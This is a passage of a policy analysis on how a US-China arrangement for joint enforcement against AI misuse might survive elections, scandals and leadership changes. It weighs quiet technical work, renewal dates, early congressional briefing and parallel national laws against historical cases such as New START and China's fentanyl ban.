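Trump also has less to offer since the midterms. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, expects a weakened president to want agreements with China more but to have to look tougher at home. A Democratic Congress could make it harder for him to keep his promises. Sun thinks Beijing will keep working with Trump but will want clearer schedules and will judge his promises by whether he can keep them. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing now fulfils its own promises step by step instead of all at once. An intelligence-sharing deal would go badly under this approach, because each side would hold back information until it saw what the other supplied.

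The next fixed date in Chinese politics is the Party Congress in autumn 2027. Xi will be 74, he has named no successor, and he may well begin a fourth term as Party leader. In the months before the congress, ambitious officials will avoid anything a rival could call a concession to the Americans. Xi will probably be freer to act afterwards, with a little over a year of Trump's term left. If Xi died or fell seriously ill, the people competing to replace him would have little reason to defend a secret arrangement with Washington that only he had wanted.

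The deal is more likely to break down in Washington than in Beijing. Trump cannot run again, and the campaign to succeed him will begin well before the November 2028 election. In spring 2020, Trump and Biden each ran advertisements accusing the other of being weak on China. Two Republicans whom many expect to run already disagree over the Nvidia affair. Vance helped Huang get his job back, while Rubio has called for a full investigation. Rivals could use Vance's role to accuse him of being soft on China, and cooperation with Beijing on AI would strengthen the accusation.

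A new president could drop a political commitment as easily as Trump left the Iran deal. More often, commitments end through neglect. Biden's officials held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round before he left office, and the two governments took more than two years to agree on another dialogue. Sun judges summits by whether they build institutions that reduce the need for presidential intervention. By that measure, the three meetings of 2026 have not yet produced much on AI.

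### Four protections and their records

Officials who wanted joint enforcement to outlast scandals, crises and changes of power could hide it in technical work, give it renewal dates, brief its likely opponents early, or build it from separate national measures. Each approach has been tried between the two countries or in American arms control.

| Protection | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
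|---|---|---|
| Quiet technical work | Removal of bomb-grade fuel from Ghana and Nigeria, 2017–18 | Laboratory exchanges, 1999 |
| Renewal dates | Science agreement, narrowed but renewed in 2024 | New START, two days from expiry in 2021 |
| Early briefing | Corker's support for New START | Kyl's refusal, after a year of courting |
| Parallel national action | China's fentanyl ban, kept through the 2022 suspension | Singapore's Megaspeed investigation |

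Ghana and Nigeria each had a small Chinese-built research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. American, Chinese and international experts replaced the fuel with a safer kind and sent the old fuel back to China, from Ghana in August 2017 and from Nigeria in December 2018, when the trade war was already under way. They worked quietly, and hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing argued about the project. But it also had advantages that an AI case would lack. Both host governments wanted it, Chinese engineers knew the reactors because China had designed them, and neither side had to reveal how it had detected a problem.

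Keeping a programme quiet also leaves it more vulnerable when a scandal comes. The Energy Department's head of intelligence, Notra Trulock, said in 1999 that a superior had stopped him the year before from briefing the House intelligence committee about Chinese spying. She denied it, but the claim let Republicans accuse Clinton's officials of a cover-up as well as carelessness. Livermore's controls may have protected secrets very well, but they could not protect the programme, because the people who had to be convinced had never seen them work. An AI programme would be safer if an outside inspector, perhaps the Government Accountability Office, checked it from the first month and reported to both Republicans and Democrats.

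Renewal dates give opponents a known date to campaign around, as Mike Gallagher did against the science agreement in 2023. They also give a government a chance to revise an agreement instead of cancelling it. Biden's officials met some of Gallagher's objections by narrowing the science agreement, and it survived. The choice of date also matters. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Biden's inauguration, and the Trump administration had not extended it. Biden, who had long since decided to extend it, did so on 3 February. A president who takes office in 2029 may have no settled view on AI cooperation with Beijing, so a renewal date in the autumn of that year would be wiser than one in the first weeks of the term.

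An arrangement that ends unless both sides renew it gives Congress some reassurance, but a distracted new president could end it by doing nothing. If it continues until one side gives notice, a president who wants to end it has to say so and explain why. Automatic expiry is better for names on a joint target list, since it would remove groups like ETIM that no longer exist, but it is better for the channel through which officials warn each other to continue until one side gives notice.

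Early briefing of Congress has the least evidence behind it, and the strongest argument for it is a case in which a president didn't do it. In 1978 Congress passed a law asking Carter to consult it before he changed the defence treaty with Taiwan. That December he gave its leaders a few hours' notice that he was recognising Beijing and ending the treaty. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which passed by 339–50 in the House and 85–4 in the Senate, with firmer language on Taiwan's security than Carter had proposed. The arms sales that led Beijing to halt nuclear talks in 2024 rest on that act, so Carter's secrecy has caused problems for both governments for more than four decades.

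The people to brief now about an AI deal are the Democrats who take over the committees in January and the Republican hawks who might write a ban. The Nvidia inquiry gives them a reason to be receptive, since several complain that they learned of the allegations too late. But briefing them would mean more people know the secret. Mast recently published export licensing records on the day of a summit, so China's security ministry would have to assume that anything given to Congress could become public.

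Parallel national action has the best record of surviving a suspension. China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control on 1 May 2019, days before Trump raised tariffs again. When Beijing stopped cooperating with Washington on drugs three years later, it left that law in force. The United States kept the benefit because the ban was Chinese law, which Chinese police enforced for their own reasons.

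But Chinese suppliers had turned to selling ingredients that the ban did not cover, mostly to Mexican gangs, and Beijing did not control three of the most important ones until September 2024, after talks had restarted. Parallel rules are not updated while talks are suspended, which in the case of drugs allowed two years of trade in new chemicals. AI developers change their methods faster than chemists do, so parallel rules on AI would go out of date sooner.

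Separate investigations also fail when governments, even friendly ones, don't share records. Singapore's police began looking into Megaspeed in February 2025 and did not learn of Washington's interest until an American inspector arrived that June. They needed records from Supermicro, the American company that had supplied the servers, and repeatedly asked American officials for help in getting them. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that the police have received only limited assistance. In February 2026 they concluded that they could not prove an offence against Alice Huang over the declarations, returned her passport and let her leave. Chinese investigators could expect even less help from Washington.

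Congress is also writing national measures into law so that they last. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Moolenaar said export controls need acts of Congress to provide "continuity between administrations". By the same reasoning, an American law against renting computers to anyone building tools to attack power grids, and a matching Chinese regulation, would survive a change of leadership in either country. Neither rule would need a joint body that a later president could abolish.

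The two governments would still need a way to contact each other quickly. In the hypothetical case, a Chinese order could make Alibaba drop the group, but the group could move to an American cloud company the same night under another name, and Beijing would have to alert Washington. The defence hotline was not among the channels that Beijing cancelled in August 2022, but China's defence minister still declined the Pentagon's call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The incident channel might be more reliable if it connected police and computer security staff who had a routine reason to talk every week, and if both presidents agreed beforehand to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan. Beijing has never publicly exempted a channel from such disputes.
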